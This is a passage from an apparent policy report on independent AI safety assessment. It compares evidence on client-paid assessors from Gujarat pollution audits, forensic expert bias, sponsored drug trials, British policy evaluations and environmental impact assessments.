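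In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for its audits, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the research.

### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the reformed system received all four changes (random assignment, central payment at a set fee, backchecks and pay for accuracy), so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the 80 per cent fall. The result would look the same if backchecks had caused the whole fall, or if neither backchecks nor random assignment worked without the other. Testing every combination of the four changes would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small even to test each change separately.

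They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could simply keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Backchecks would be less effective if plants still chose the auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. And an auditor chosen at random but paid less than the measurements cost would still have a reason to skip them.

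The timing of the accuracy payments offers some evidence of their effect. During the first year, reported pollution at plants in the reformed system gradually fell, presumably because the plants were cleaning up. When the payments began in the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary plants. The payments probably caused the jump, but the researchers didn't assign them at random, so another change at the same time could have contributed. Even in the first year, before accuracy affected their pay, auditors in the reformed system reported more pollution than auditors at the ordinary plants.

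Checking alone may also make auditors report more accurately, though Duflo and colleagues call the evidence tentative. Auditors at the ordinary plants didn't expect anyone to repeat their measurements. Once the colleges began repeating them, audit firms that had recently had a plant checked reported more accurately at other ordinary plants, even though those plants still chose and paid them. No comparison in the study isolates the effect of random assignment or central payment, so the experiment's support for the prediction about repeat business comes only from the combined changes.

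The experiment shows that auditors can report much more honestly under a fixed price. In the first year of the reform, auditors received a flat fee that didn't depend on their hours or findings. The reform changed the size of the fee and who chose the auditor, paid the bill and checked the work. The experiment provides no evidence about client-defined questions or approval rights, because under both systems the regulations fixed the measurements and required every report to go to the regulator.

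### Backchecks for AI assessments

AI testing currently resembles Gujarat's ordinary system more than the reformed one. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. But fabricated results are probably rarer in AI, because Gujarat's plants could make payment depend on the report's findings, which OpenAI says it never does, and because many AI assessors are nonprofits that care about the answer.

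Gujarat's backchecks worked because a second team could put the same kind of instrument in the same pipe and expect a similar reading. Some parts of an AI assessment can be checked this way. If the company keeps a copy of the tested model, another team can rerun 50 of the 500 tasks and read the logs, and it would soon discover that the first assessor hadn't read them. But nobody has an instrument that measures how dangerous a model is. A repeat test also has the same limits as the original, so a team that reran the coding agent's ten-minute tasks would still miss what the agent did on longer runs.

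Where no reference measurement exists, a regulator could create one. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the person monitoring it reports the change. For AI, engineers could train hidden faults into 20 copies of a model and ask the assessor to look for problems. Suppose the assessor finds the faults in 12 of them, and that one real model in five has a serious fault. If the assessor raises no false alarms, a clean report on a real model would leave about a 9 per cent chance that it has a serious fault. The true figure would probably be higher, because engineers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

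Random assignment would also be harder in AI. The researchers in Gujarat could draw on dozens of certified audit firms, while a central body assigning AI assessors would have far fewer to choose from, and each would repeatedly assess the same companies. The plants reduced their pollution because a regulator could cut off their electricity. More honest AI assessments might not make models safer unless somebody could act on a bad result.

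### Forensic experts who read the same files

American courts ask psychologists and psychiatrists to estimate how likely a sex offender is to commit another crime. Like AI assessors, these experts often have no correct answer to check their judgement against for years, if ever. In real cases, experts hired by the state give the same offenders higher psychopathy scores than experts hired by the defence do. *Do PCL-R Scores from State or Defense Experts Best Predict Future Misconduct* (Boccaccini, Turner and colleagues, 2012) cites an earlier finding that the gap was more than 0.83 standard deviations. But lawyers look for experts likely to agree with them, so the gap could exist even if no expert changed an opinion to suit a client.

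In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) used deception to prevent lawyers from choosing the experts. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review offenders' files, and led some to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes the procedure most fully. The experts received two days of free training in two standard methods of scoring risk, and returned a few weeks later for what they thought was a large consulting job. Each met a supposed lawyer for one side, who made slightly slanted remarks and hinted at more paid work. Every expert then scored the same four offenders for $400.

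Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap between the two groups' average scores was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would have given a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 times in 100, compared with 50 if the side made no difference. Other gaps were smaller, and not every expert showed a bias. Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that most people in this line of work try to be objective.

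The client had more influence on scores from the PCL-R, which asks the expert to judge psychopathic traits, than on scores from the Static-99R, which works mainly from facts such as an offender's age and past convictions. But a strict scoring method doesn't remove all discretion. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators that found signs of allegiance in how they reported and explained Static-99R scores. For example, they could choose which of four groups of offenders to compare a person with. Similarly, an assessor who counts an AI model's successes by a fixed rule can still choose whether to compare the result with last year's model or with a human expert.

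Because the fee was the same for both sides, price can't explain the difference in scores. But the experiment didn't separate the possible effects of the client's identity, the lawyer's slanted remarks and the hint of more work. Murrie and colleagues showed that being hired by one side can change an expert's judgement, but not how much of the change came from the hope of repeat business.

Experts also choose whom they work for. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) reports a survey of 206 forensic psychologists about whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. About 9 per cent would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution, and this group was the most opposed to the death penalty. None would work only for the prosecution, and 20 per cent would refuse all death penalty cases. In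 AI, the researchers who most distrust the companies may refuse to work for them, which would leave assessors who are friendlier to the companies even if no contract changed anyone's views.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of alleged child sexual abuse and told each of them that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had asked for their opinion. The client made no statistically significant difference to how credible they rated the allegation. But when judging which evidence was most important, those working for the defence put slightly more emphasis on the weaknesses in the child's account than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. Neither group differed significantly from those working for the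 court. Half the participants also had to list the evidence in a table and test it against rival explanations, but this didn't reduce the bias. The participants knew they were in an online study and earned vouchers worth a few euros, so they had less reason to please a client than Murrie's experts did.

Otzipka and Volbert reviewed evidence suggesting that allegiance is strongest in ambiguous cases, and much of AI testing is ambiguous. Two careful people may disagree about whether a model that ignored an instruction misunderstood it or meant to disobey. The bias could also affect the summary without affecting the score, for example if an assessor reports the right number of dangerous answers but spends most of the summary on the safeguards that worked.

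Researchers could use Murrie's method directly on AI assessors, because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. They could give experienced graders the same 200 records of a model's behaviour, tell half the graders that the developer had hired them and the other half that a regulator had, and compare the scores. Any consistent difference between the groups would have to come from the graders' beliefs about who hired them.

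### Bias the assessor doesn't notice

A client can get a favourable report in several ways. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) distinguishes the "hired gun", who says what the client wants despite knowing that a less welcome answer is correct, from the expert who unconsciously leans toward the team and the outlier whose sincere but unusual views happen to suit the client. Much of the false reporting in Gujarat must have been deliberate, since an auditor would almost certainly know if he hadn't taken a sample. In Murrie's experiment, the scores alone don't show whether an expert was trying to win more work or had sincerely come to see the offender as the lawyer did.

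Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to separate the two kinds of bias. They began by asking 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms to read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half imagined that they were advising a potential investor. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, and the investor's advisers 21 per cent. The gap appeared even though no real client was involved and the consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias". It isn't clear which group was closer to the truth, because someone advising an investor may be too strict.

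The next experiment used 112 members of the public in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. They all read the same information about a company for sale, and the advisers reported to their clients on what it was worth. Each adviser then gave a second valuation that only the researchers would see, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Advisers who had knowingly exaggerated for their clients would have given honest private estimates to earn the bonus.

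The advisers recognized that their role might have biased them, but they underestimated how much. Those working for sellers thought their role had raised their estimate by about $0.9 million, and those working for buyers thought their role had lowered it by $0.1 million, but the two groups' average estimates were nearly $8 million apart.

Moore and colleagues also varied the advisers' pay. Some received a flat $9, some a share of the client's gain, and some a small fee plus whatever future business the client chose to give them. The advisers' private valuations were biased under all three arrangements, and the bias didn't differ significantly between them. With only 56 advisers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. Still, it shows that a flat fee doesn't guarantee a neutral opinion, and an AI assessor with a guaranteed fee is in roughly the same position as the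 advisers who received the flat $9.

In a third experiment, every adviser received the flat fee, but the experimenters varied how well advisers knew the client. Some never met the client, some sat beside the client and exchanged only paperwork, and some spent a few minutes getting acquainted first. The private valuations again favoured the client. Advisers who never met their client were somewhat less biased than the rest, but the differences between the three groups weren't statistically significant. A few minutes of conversation is also a poor guide to the effect of spending weeks or months with a client in an embedded assessment.

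Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the private valuations may have another explanation, since the advisers had already given their clients an opinion and may have wanted to appear consistent. The reward for accuracy was also small, and nobody risked punishment for a false report. The experiments therefore show that people can fail to give a neutral answer even when they have a reason to try, but not that professionals facing lawsuits would be equally biased. The problem may worsen over a longer process. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, propose a theory of "moral seduction", in which conflicts of interest compromise professionals without their realising how compromised they have become.

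The two kinds of bias need different remedies. The threat of a backcheck discourages an auditor from inventing readings, but an assessor who sincerely believes a biased conclusion doesn't expect the check to find anything wrong. Feedback may not help either. After their experiment, Murrie and Boccaccini sent the experts their scores to let them compare themselves with the others, yet many still saw bias as other people's problem, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. The forensic psychologist Randy Otto told the magazine that his colleagues tend to say "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me".

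A version of Moore's private valuation could help to distinguish deliberate softening from sincere over-optimism in AI assessments. Before writing its report, an assessor could give a third party a sealed estimate of the chance that users will discover a serious fault within six months, and earn a bonus if its estimates prove accurate over many models. If the sealed estimates are regularly more pessimistic than the reports, the assessor is softening its findings, either by choice or because the client is making it do so. If both are too optimistic, the assessor probably believes what it writes, and a guaranteed right to publish wouldn't correct the error.

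Unconscious bias is easier to prevent when the person making the judgement doesn't know who the client is. An assessor could mix records from the client's model with records from other companies' models and remove the names before giving them to graders. Graders could recognise some models by their style, and the people who negotiate access and write the final report would still know the client. But graders make many of the borderline judgements in an AI test, and hiding the client's name from them takes little effort.

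## Sponsored and independent studies compared: drug trials and policy evaluations

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on whether a client's money affects the findings. Most published drug trials name their funder, so a researcher can collect the trials of a class of drugs, sort them by funder, and compare how often the results favour the drug. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence since the mid-1990s. There is a smaller body of evidence from British policy evaluation, where the client is a ministry that wants its reform to succeed.

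### Drug trials sorted by funder

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing sponsored and independent studies for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. Studies of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on effectiveness when industry sponsored them, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 in 100 independent studies reported favourable results, about 76 in 100 sponsored studies would. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 1.17 to 1.37 for results and 1.19 to 1.51 for conclusions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as only moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers compared findings on harm, too few to show whether sponsored studies reported more favourable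 findings.

The reviewers also looked for careless methods. Sponsored studies did no worse at assigning patients to treatments at random, preventing the staff who enrolled them from knowing which treatment came next, keeping track of everyone, or reporting all the outcomes they had planned to measure. They were 1.25 times as likely to have satisfactory blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who received which treatment.

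If sponsored trials favoured the drug because researchers cut corners, they should fail more of the standard quality checks than independent trials do. They don't, which suggests that the main problem in drug research is findings that confirm what the sponsor hoped for, and that paying for more hours of work on each trial would leave most of the gap between sponsored and independent results. But the checks cover how carefully researchers made a comparison, not whether it was fair. A trial of a new drug against too small a dose of an old one can pass every check, just as the assessor of the coding agent could do flawless work on 500 tasks that were too short. Drug makers also have strong reasons to make their trials pass, since regulators scrutinise them before approving a drug. AI assessors face no comparable scrutiny, so sloppy work may be a bigger problem in AI than in medicine.

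Some of the bias enters during the write-up. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions agreed with results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others. A company's summary of an AI assessment could similarly be more favorable than the assessor's own numbers.

The evidence is weaker for reviews of earlier research. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of 23 without known industry funding, although most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias. That sample is small, and in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) searched more widely but couldn't tell whether financial conflicts of interest are associated with different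 results.

### Whether companies simply test better drugs

Companies might get better results because they test better drugs. The average late-stage trial costs $35 million, according to a figure cited in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), so a drug maker has good reason to drop weak candidates early. Academic researchers may test a drug that is unlikely to work because the question interests them. Oostrom found that companies fund trials of more effective drugs than governments and universities do, and that they also choose weaker drugs for comparison. Simply sorting trials by funder therefore can't separate the effects of these choices from any bias in the trials themselves.

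To separate them, Oostrom compared trials in which different funders had tested the same pair of drugs. Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and funded trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac for the next decade and a half. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All 17 trials compared the same two drugs and were randomised and blinded.

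The main analysis covers 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For antidepressants, the outcome was the share of patients whose depression score had fallen by at least half at about eight weeks. On average, a drug was 0.35 standard deviations more effective than the placebo or the weakest treatment in its trial. The same drug, tested against the same comparator, did 0.17 standard deviations better when its manufacturer was involved, about half the average advantage. It was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective treatment in the trial, where the average likelihood was 39 per cent.

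In sponsored trials of paroxetine, another antidepressant, 47 per cent of patients on the drug improved, compared with 31 per cent of those on a placebo, a difference of 16 points. In the other trials, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent, a difference of two. The drug's advantage over the placebo was therefore 14 points larger in the sponsored trials. Patients on the placebo also did better in the sponsored trials, so the two sets of trials probably differed in their patients or their scoring. Subtracting the placebo result removes whatever affected both groups equally.

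Timing might explain a gap between two tests of the same drug, though a difference in drug quality can't. Companies tend to test a drug early, and one that was approved after a few lucky trials will look worse in later ones. When Oostrom allowed for the years since approval, the estimate fell from 0.17 to 0.14 standard deviations and remained statistically significant. The result is less certain for antipsychotics, which made up about a quarter of the data and showed no significant effect when analyzed alone.

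Studies by competing companies provide another check. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed research on whether statins, which lower cholesterol, are worth their price. Every company-sponsored study found that the company's own statin was good value compared with the alternatives, including competing statins. One company may well have the best statin, but these findings can't all be right.

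Oostrom's method would suit AI because two assessors can test identical copies of a model, whereas two drug trials never have identical patients. If a company hired one assessor and a regulator hired the other, a difference between their reports couldn't be due to the quality of the model. A study would need several pairs of assessors, since any two teams may disagree for reasons unrelated to their clients.

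In animal studies of statins, teams without industry funding reported larger benefits than industry-sponsored teams did, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs to know whether the drug works. Yet 18 of the 19 sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 others, a difference that could be due to chance.

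### The trials that never appeared

Unpublished trials probably account for much of the difference that Oostrom found. Oostrom obtained results from 77 of them. Trials involving a drug's manufacturer were much more likely to be published if the drug did well, while in other trials the result made little difference to publication. Journals published many trials with disappointing results, so their preferences can't be the whole explanation.

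The share of the gap that these trials explain depends on how many more exist. Adding the 77 to the analysis reduces the effect of sponsorship by 20 per cent. If each of the 77 represents four trials, the reduction is about 50 per cent. If researchers ran four trials for every one in the whole sample, it is about 90 per cent. Oostrom chose the factor of four because the sample contained results for only 23 per cent of the 163 suitable antidepressant trials publicly registered between 2006 and 2010. All these estimates are imprecise, and the larger two assume that the missing trials resemble the 77 that came to light.

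This pattern matches the prediction about approval rights, that a client who can withhold reports benefits when readers don't know how many exist. The effect of sponsorship also shrank after medical journals began requiring advance registration. But Oostrom's data don't show who decided not to publish, or whether a contract gave the sponsor that power. Some researchers may not have bothered to write up a dull result.

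### How to tilt a trial without false data

A client can also bias a trial before it begins by choosing what the researchers compare and measure. Both choices have equivalents in AI testing.

| Choice | In a drug trial | In a test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | A weak rival, or a placebo instead of the best existing treatment | An old model with poor safeguards |
| Dose | Too little of the rival drug to work well, or so much that it causes side effects | Too little computing power for a dangerous ability to show |
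| Endpoint (the outcome that counts) | The measure on which the drug does best | How often the model refuses, instead of how much harm its answers could do |
| Population | Patients who are likely to respond | Users who state their bad intentions openly |
| Length | An end date before the benefit fades or the harm appears | Tasks of ten minutes for an agent that will run all day |
| Publication | Only the trials that went well | Only the most reassuring assessment |

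The choice of population can greatly affect a study's results. The Asymptomatic Carotid Atherosclerosis Study, a trial of surgery to prevent strokes, accepted only surgeons with excellent safety records and at first rejected 40 per cent of applicants. Vaganay (2016), in *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations*, cites a later analysis of 46 sets of operations in which deaths from the surgery were eight times as common as in the trial. The trial's results could therefore be accurate for its own surgeons and still mislead patients treated by others.

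Oostrom describes a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy. In 1996 a review without industry sponsorship concluded that it worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran its own trial and found the herb ineffective for major depression. Critics replied that Pfizer had chosen patients too ill for anyone to expect the herb to help. Both findings may be correct, because they concern different patients.

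A company can choose which endpoint its trial measures, as Merck did with its painkiller Vioxx. After Vioxx went on sale, Merck ran a trial whose stated purpose was to show that it caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, an older drug. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A company can also measure many outcomes and emphasise the best. A useless drug has about a 2.5 per cent chance of looking significantly better than a placebo on one outcome, but a 12 per cent chance on at least one of five unrelated outcomes.

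These choices reinforce one another. Suppose a new drug and an older rival each help 50 per cent of patients at the proper dose, but the rival helps only 42 per cent at half that dose. The new drug's maker gives each drug to 200 patients and hopes for a statistically significant result in its own drug's favour.

| Dose of the rival drug | Chance of a win in one trial | Chance of at least one win in three trials |
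|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.5% | 7% |
| Half | 36% | 74% |

Although the two drugs are equally good, the company has a 74 per cent chance of publishing a properly randomised, accurately reported study in which its own drug wins if it halves the rival's dose, runs three trials and publishes only the best. Increasing the trial size to 400 patients on each drug raises the chance of a win in one trial against the half dose from 36 to 62 per cent, because a larger trial is more likely to detect the difference that the company created. Funding larger trials without checking the doses would therefore produce misleading results more often.

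It is less clear how much companies gain from such choices. Oostrom found that sponsored trials of a given pair of drugs were similar to other trials of that pair in dose, length, number of patients and severity of illness. Measurable trial features explained about 4 per cent of the effect of sponsorship, though the true share could be as high as 45 per cent. But the analysis compares the same pairs of drugs on a standard outcome, so it can't measure the effect of choosing a weak rival drug or a convenient endpoint. Oostrom also suggests that design may matter less in psychiatry, because it is hard to predict which patients a drug will help.

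### What a contract research organisation decides

A contract research organisation (CRO) that runs a drug trial typically recruits hospitals and doctors, checks that they follow the protocol (the trial's written plan) and collects the data. It may also analyse the data and draft the report. Its contract commonly ties payment to steps the sponsor can count, such as opening a site, enrolling a patient or delivering the finished database. The sponsor normally settles the comparator, doses, endpoints, patients and length when it approves the protocol, and usually has a large say in what happens to the results. Under international guidelines on clinical trials, sponsors can hand over their duties to a CRO but remain responsible for the quality of the work.

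A CRO working for a fixed price therefore has the usual reason to save effort, for example by checking fewer hospital records. But it has little influence over most of the choices that bias a trial, so it can do excellent work on an unfair comparison. An AI assessor who runs 500 prescribed tasks is in a similar position. An assessor who designs the tests has more control than most CROs, and so more opportunity to correct a lenient question or to please the client.

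Lundh and colleagues and Oostrom sorted trials by sponsor, not by who ran them, so their results don't show whether trials run by CROs favour the sponsor more than trials that companies run themselves. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides some indirect evidence. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the 303 trials with only industry funding and 80 per cent of the 106 with both industry and other funding. Sorting the trials by who analysed the data gave a smaller difference, which could be due to chance. Results favoured the sponsor in 93 per cent of trials with only industry analysts and 87 per cent of the rest. Trials with striking results probably attract more citations, so these percentages are unlikely to be typical.

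A researcher could isolate the contractor's effect by comparing trials that one sponsor ran itself with trials of the same pair of drugs that it gave to a CRO. Until someone does this, the drug evidence is mainly about clients. Their involvement is associated with more favorable results, but there is little evidence on whether a fixed-scope contract adds to the problem.

### British pilots and the ministries that paid for them

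Between 1997 and 2010, British ministries often piloted reforms in a few areas before extending them nationwide, and usually hired outside researchers to evaluate the pilots. Vaganay (2014) examined 233 of these pilots in employment, education and criminal justice for a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Evidence-based policy or policy-based evidence?* The thesis tested for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief or commitment.

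Vaganay compared reforms the government had publicly committed to with reforms it hadn't, because too few pilots had independent evaluations to compare results by funder, as medical researchers do. If ministries used research to confirm decisions they had already made, the reforms with a public commitment should have had shorter pilots, more promising locations and more flattering reports.

Only the length of the pilots fitted this prediction. The average pilot lasted about 20 months. After allowing for the department and the type of evaluation, Vaganay found that the odds of a pilot ending in any given month were three to three and a half times as high if the government had already said it intended to extend the reform nationwide as they were for other pilots. But pilots of reforms promised in Labour's election manifesto were no shorter than the rest, and an approaching election made no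 difference either.

A ministry may choose a short pilot for reasons other than bias. If it has already decided to go ahead with a reform, it may want to fix practical problems, which takes less time than measuring whether the reform works. Either way, evaluators with less time are less likely to discover that a reform has failed. These pilots are some of the most direct evidence that a client's commitment can affect the deadline in a fixed-scope contract.

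Vaganay later studied in more detail where 68 employment pilots were held. Officials chose among 40 job-centre districts and seldom tried to make their choices nationally representative. They could have made their policies look better by testing them in easy places, but apparently they didn't. They were no more likely to choose districts with a good record of getting people into work, even when the government had committed itself to the reform. They more often chose districts with many benefit claimants, perhaps because a pilot needs enough participants.

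Vaganay's thesis analysed six reports and found little sign that evaluators had distorted disappointing results. The evidence changed when *Outcome Reporting Bias in Government-Sponsored Policy Evaluations* (Vaganay, 2016) extended the analysis to 13 reports, all on pilots that had failed to show a significant benefit on their main measure. Every report contained at least one feature that medical researchers associate with spin (presenting a result as better than it is).

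Some of these features are quite innocent. Vaganay counted missing statistics, for example, and searches for subgroups that had benefited, even where the evaluators acknowledged that they were only exploring. Without those two categories, nine of the 13 reports still contained spin. The evaluators of Pathways to Work, a scheme to help people on incapacity benefit find jobs, treated a result as significant although it missed the usual threshold. They justified this by saying that their survey of 3,291 participants was small. Evaluators of another scheme for the same department had fewer than 3,000 participants and kept to the usual threshold. In a report on restorative justice, which brings offenders and victims together, the headline finding of the summary was the eleventh outcome in the results, the only one with a significant effect across all the sites.

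Reports on reforms that senior ministers had announced contained slightly less spin than the others. This is the opposite of what we would expect if ministers' commitment to a reform caused the spin, though with 13 reports the difference may be chance. Vaganay suggests that the researchers themselves may have introduced the spin, but nobody can tell without a comparison group of independent evaluations. The ministry could influence the text, since its invitation to bid for the Pathways evaluation gave officials the right to comment on and approve draft reports. The thesis also cites an argument that a client's main power over a contractor is its control over when to accept and release the work.

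Vaganay concluded in the thesis that bias was more limited in British policy research than in drug trials. One reason may be that, by Vaganay's account, ministries published virtually all their evaluations in this period, while withheld trials probably explain much of the difference Oostrom found. The employment ministry also told Vaganay, in reply to a freedom of information request, that it had blocked none of the relevant studies. However, Oliver (2016), in *Government buries its own research*, accuses the government of hiding research that appears to contradict its policies. Outsiders can't easily check whether studies were withheld, because nobody had to register an evaluation before it began.

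Many British evaluations had the more basic weakness that they couldn't reliably show whether a policy had worked. The National Audit Office's *Evaluation in government* (2013) found that only 14 of 34 evaluations provided sufficient evidence of a policy's impact. At the employment ministry, which had a strong research staff, about eight in ten evaluations met that standard. Its evaluators were also mostly outside contractors, so contracting out doesn't by itself make research superficial.

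## Commissioned reports checked against outcomes: environmental assessments and inspections

When sponsored and independent drug trials disagree, the comparison alone doesn't show which side is right. Researchers can check environmental forecasts more directly, by comparing them with the finished project. They usually can't check car and factory inspections this way, but there are enough inspections to show how findings change when the assessor hopes a customer will come back.

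### How a developer commissions an environmental assessment

The United States introduced environmental impact assessment (EIA) in 1970, and governments around the world now rely on it. The developer usually hires and pays the consultants. Early in the process, the developer and the authority agree on terms of reference, which list the effects to study, the area to cover and how far ahead to look. *Does regulation delay mines?* (2024) reports that a mining company in British Columbia, Canada, also pays the province $250,000 in fees. American federal law makes a government agency, rather than the developer, responsible for the report, although that agency may also want the project built.

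The consultants talk to the people affected, list the project's possible effects and propose mitigation (measures to avoid, reduce or compensate for harm). They then judge which of the remaining effects are "significant". Officials weigh the significant harms against the promised benefits, such as jobs and taxes, and decide whether to approve the project.

A developer that commissions an environmental assessment usually has less control over it than an AI company has over a safety test it commissions. The authority has a say in what the assessment examines, and the public can often read the finished report. But the developer still chooses the consultants, can comment on their drafts and may have other projects to offer them.

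### Vague forecasts, random errors and errors that favour the developer

A forecast can be inaccurate without being biased. Suppose a consultant forecasts how loud traffic from ten new roads will be at the nearest homes.

| Fault | Forecast | Later measurements | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | "Some increase in noise" at every road | Anything from 55 to 65 decibels | Caution, haste or a wish to avoid blame |
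| Random error | 60 decibels at every road | 55 decibels at five roads and 65 at the other five | Too little work, or a subject that is hard to predict |
| Directional error | 60 decibels at every road | 65 decibels at all ten | A wish to please the developer, or a flaw in the method |

No measurement could show the vague forecast to be wrong. The random and directional forecasts are both off by five decibels at every road, so an audit that reported only the size of the errors would give them the same score.

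Many real forecasts cannot be checked. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, used site visits, interviews and documents to follow up 865 predictions about 28 British projects. They could test only 488, or 56 per cent. Of those, a respectable 79 per cent were accurate or nearly accurate, but that is only 44 per cent of all the predictions. If every untested prediction was also right, the figure would be 88 per cent. Loose wording can make a prediction untestable, but so can a lack of measurements from before or after construction, which may not be the consultant's fault.

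Vagueness can also make forecasts look better than they are. In a cross-section of 29 American reports from the early decades of EIA, only 30 per cent of the 239 forecasts were clearly close to what happened, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague. Few forecasts were plainly wrong, and even fewer effects were unexpected.

In 1991, R. C. Buckley found that the predictions in 181 Australian reports were less than 50 per cent accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments?* The British figure of 79 per cent counts near misses as successes and leaves out every prediction that Wood and his co-authors couldn't test, so the difference doesn't prove that Australian consultants were worse than British ones.

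These percentages don't show whether the wrong forecasts favoured the developer. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, describes the follow-up research as mixed. Its *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment* notes that reports rarely miss an effect entirely but often overestimate or underestimate it. If consultants mainly wrote what developers hoped to read, they should underestimate harm far more often than overestimate it. EIANZ gives no count of each kind of error, so its summary can't rule out a moderate bias towards developers, but it doesn't suggest that all the errors are in one direction.

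### Promised jobs and taxes

Forecasts of a project's benefits do err in a clear direction, towards overestimates. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the forecasts for three coal mines in British Columbia with company accounts and other public records. The mines delivered 59 per cent of the forecast jobs and 34 per cent of the forecast corporate tax. The mining industry's association told CTV News that the information was outdated and gave an inaccurate picture of the mines' economic effects.

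*Does regulation delay mines?* extended the comparison to all 27 mines the province had approved since 1995 that should have opened by 2022, apart from a few with too little public information. The three coal mines are among them, so the two audits aren't fully independent.

| Benefit | Mines with enough data | Average share delivered | Of these, mines that had opened | Average share delivered by those |
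|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 24 | 23% | 11 | About half |
| Jobs | 17 | 12% | 4 | About half |
| Corporate tax | 14 | Less than 1% | 1 | 7% |

The low averages mostly reflect the 13 mines that never opened, usually because of commodity prices, financing or other business problems. The method is also strict, since a mine that opened late scored zero for the missing years and nothing it produced after its forecast closing date counted. Even so, the mines that did open delivered only about half their forecast output, though two slightly exceeded their production forecasts and another employed more people than forecast.

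Selection could explain some of the optimism. Suppose 100 projects would each create 100 jobs, and honest forecasters predict 150 jobs for half of them and 50 for the rest. The forecasts are right on average, but if only projects with forecasts of at least 100 jobs go ahead, the forecast for every approved project will be 50 per cent too high. The government probably did little of this selecting in British Columbia, since it approved 33 mines between 1995 and 2022 and only five other applications were rejected. Mining companies may have done more of it by dropping unpromising projects before applying.

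The companies may also have believed their own forecasts, since their investors lose money when a mine fails. But a permit can be worth having even if the mine may never open. Under the province's earlier laws, a company that had made a substantial start on construction could keep its approval indefinitely and wait for prices to rise. This gave companies a reason to present a doubtful mine as sound.

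Officials could discourage inflated promises by checking them later. *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector* (Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey, 2025) reports that no government agency or ministry systematically verifies how much of the promised benefit arrives. The Gujarat auditors were in a similar situation before the colleges began repeating their measurements.

The evidence on benefits is more informative about clients than about consultants, because a forecast of jobs or output probably comes from the mining company's business plan, and the consultant may do little more than copy it into the report. An AI assessor does something similar if it accepts a company's figure for how often a safeguard blocks dangerous requests and bases its conclusion on it. The conclusion could then be too favourable even if the assessor's work was careful.

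### How a serious harm becomes an insignificant one

A report can also favour the developer by making harm seem small enough to accept. In *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020) examined 68 reports from British Columbia, California, Veracruz in Mexico, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. Most of the reports were begun between 2012 and 2015. The researchers assessed whether the reports met the research standards of the sciences they drew on, but didn't visit the finished projects.

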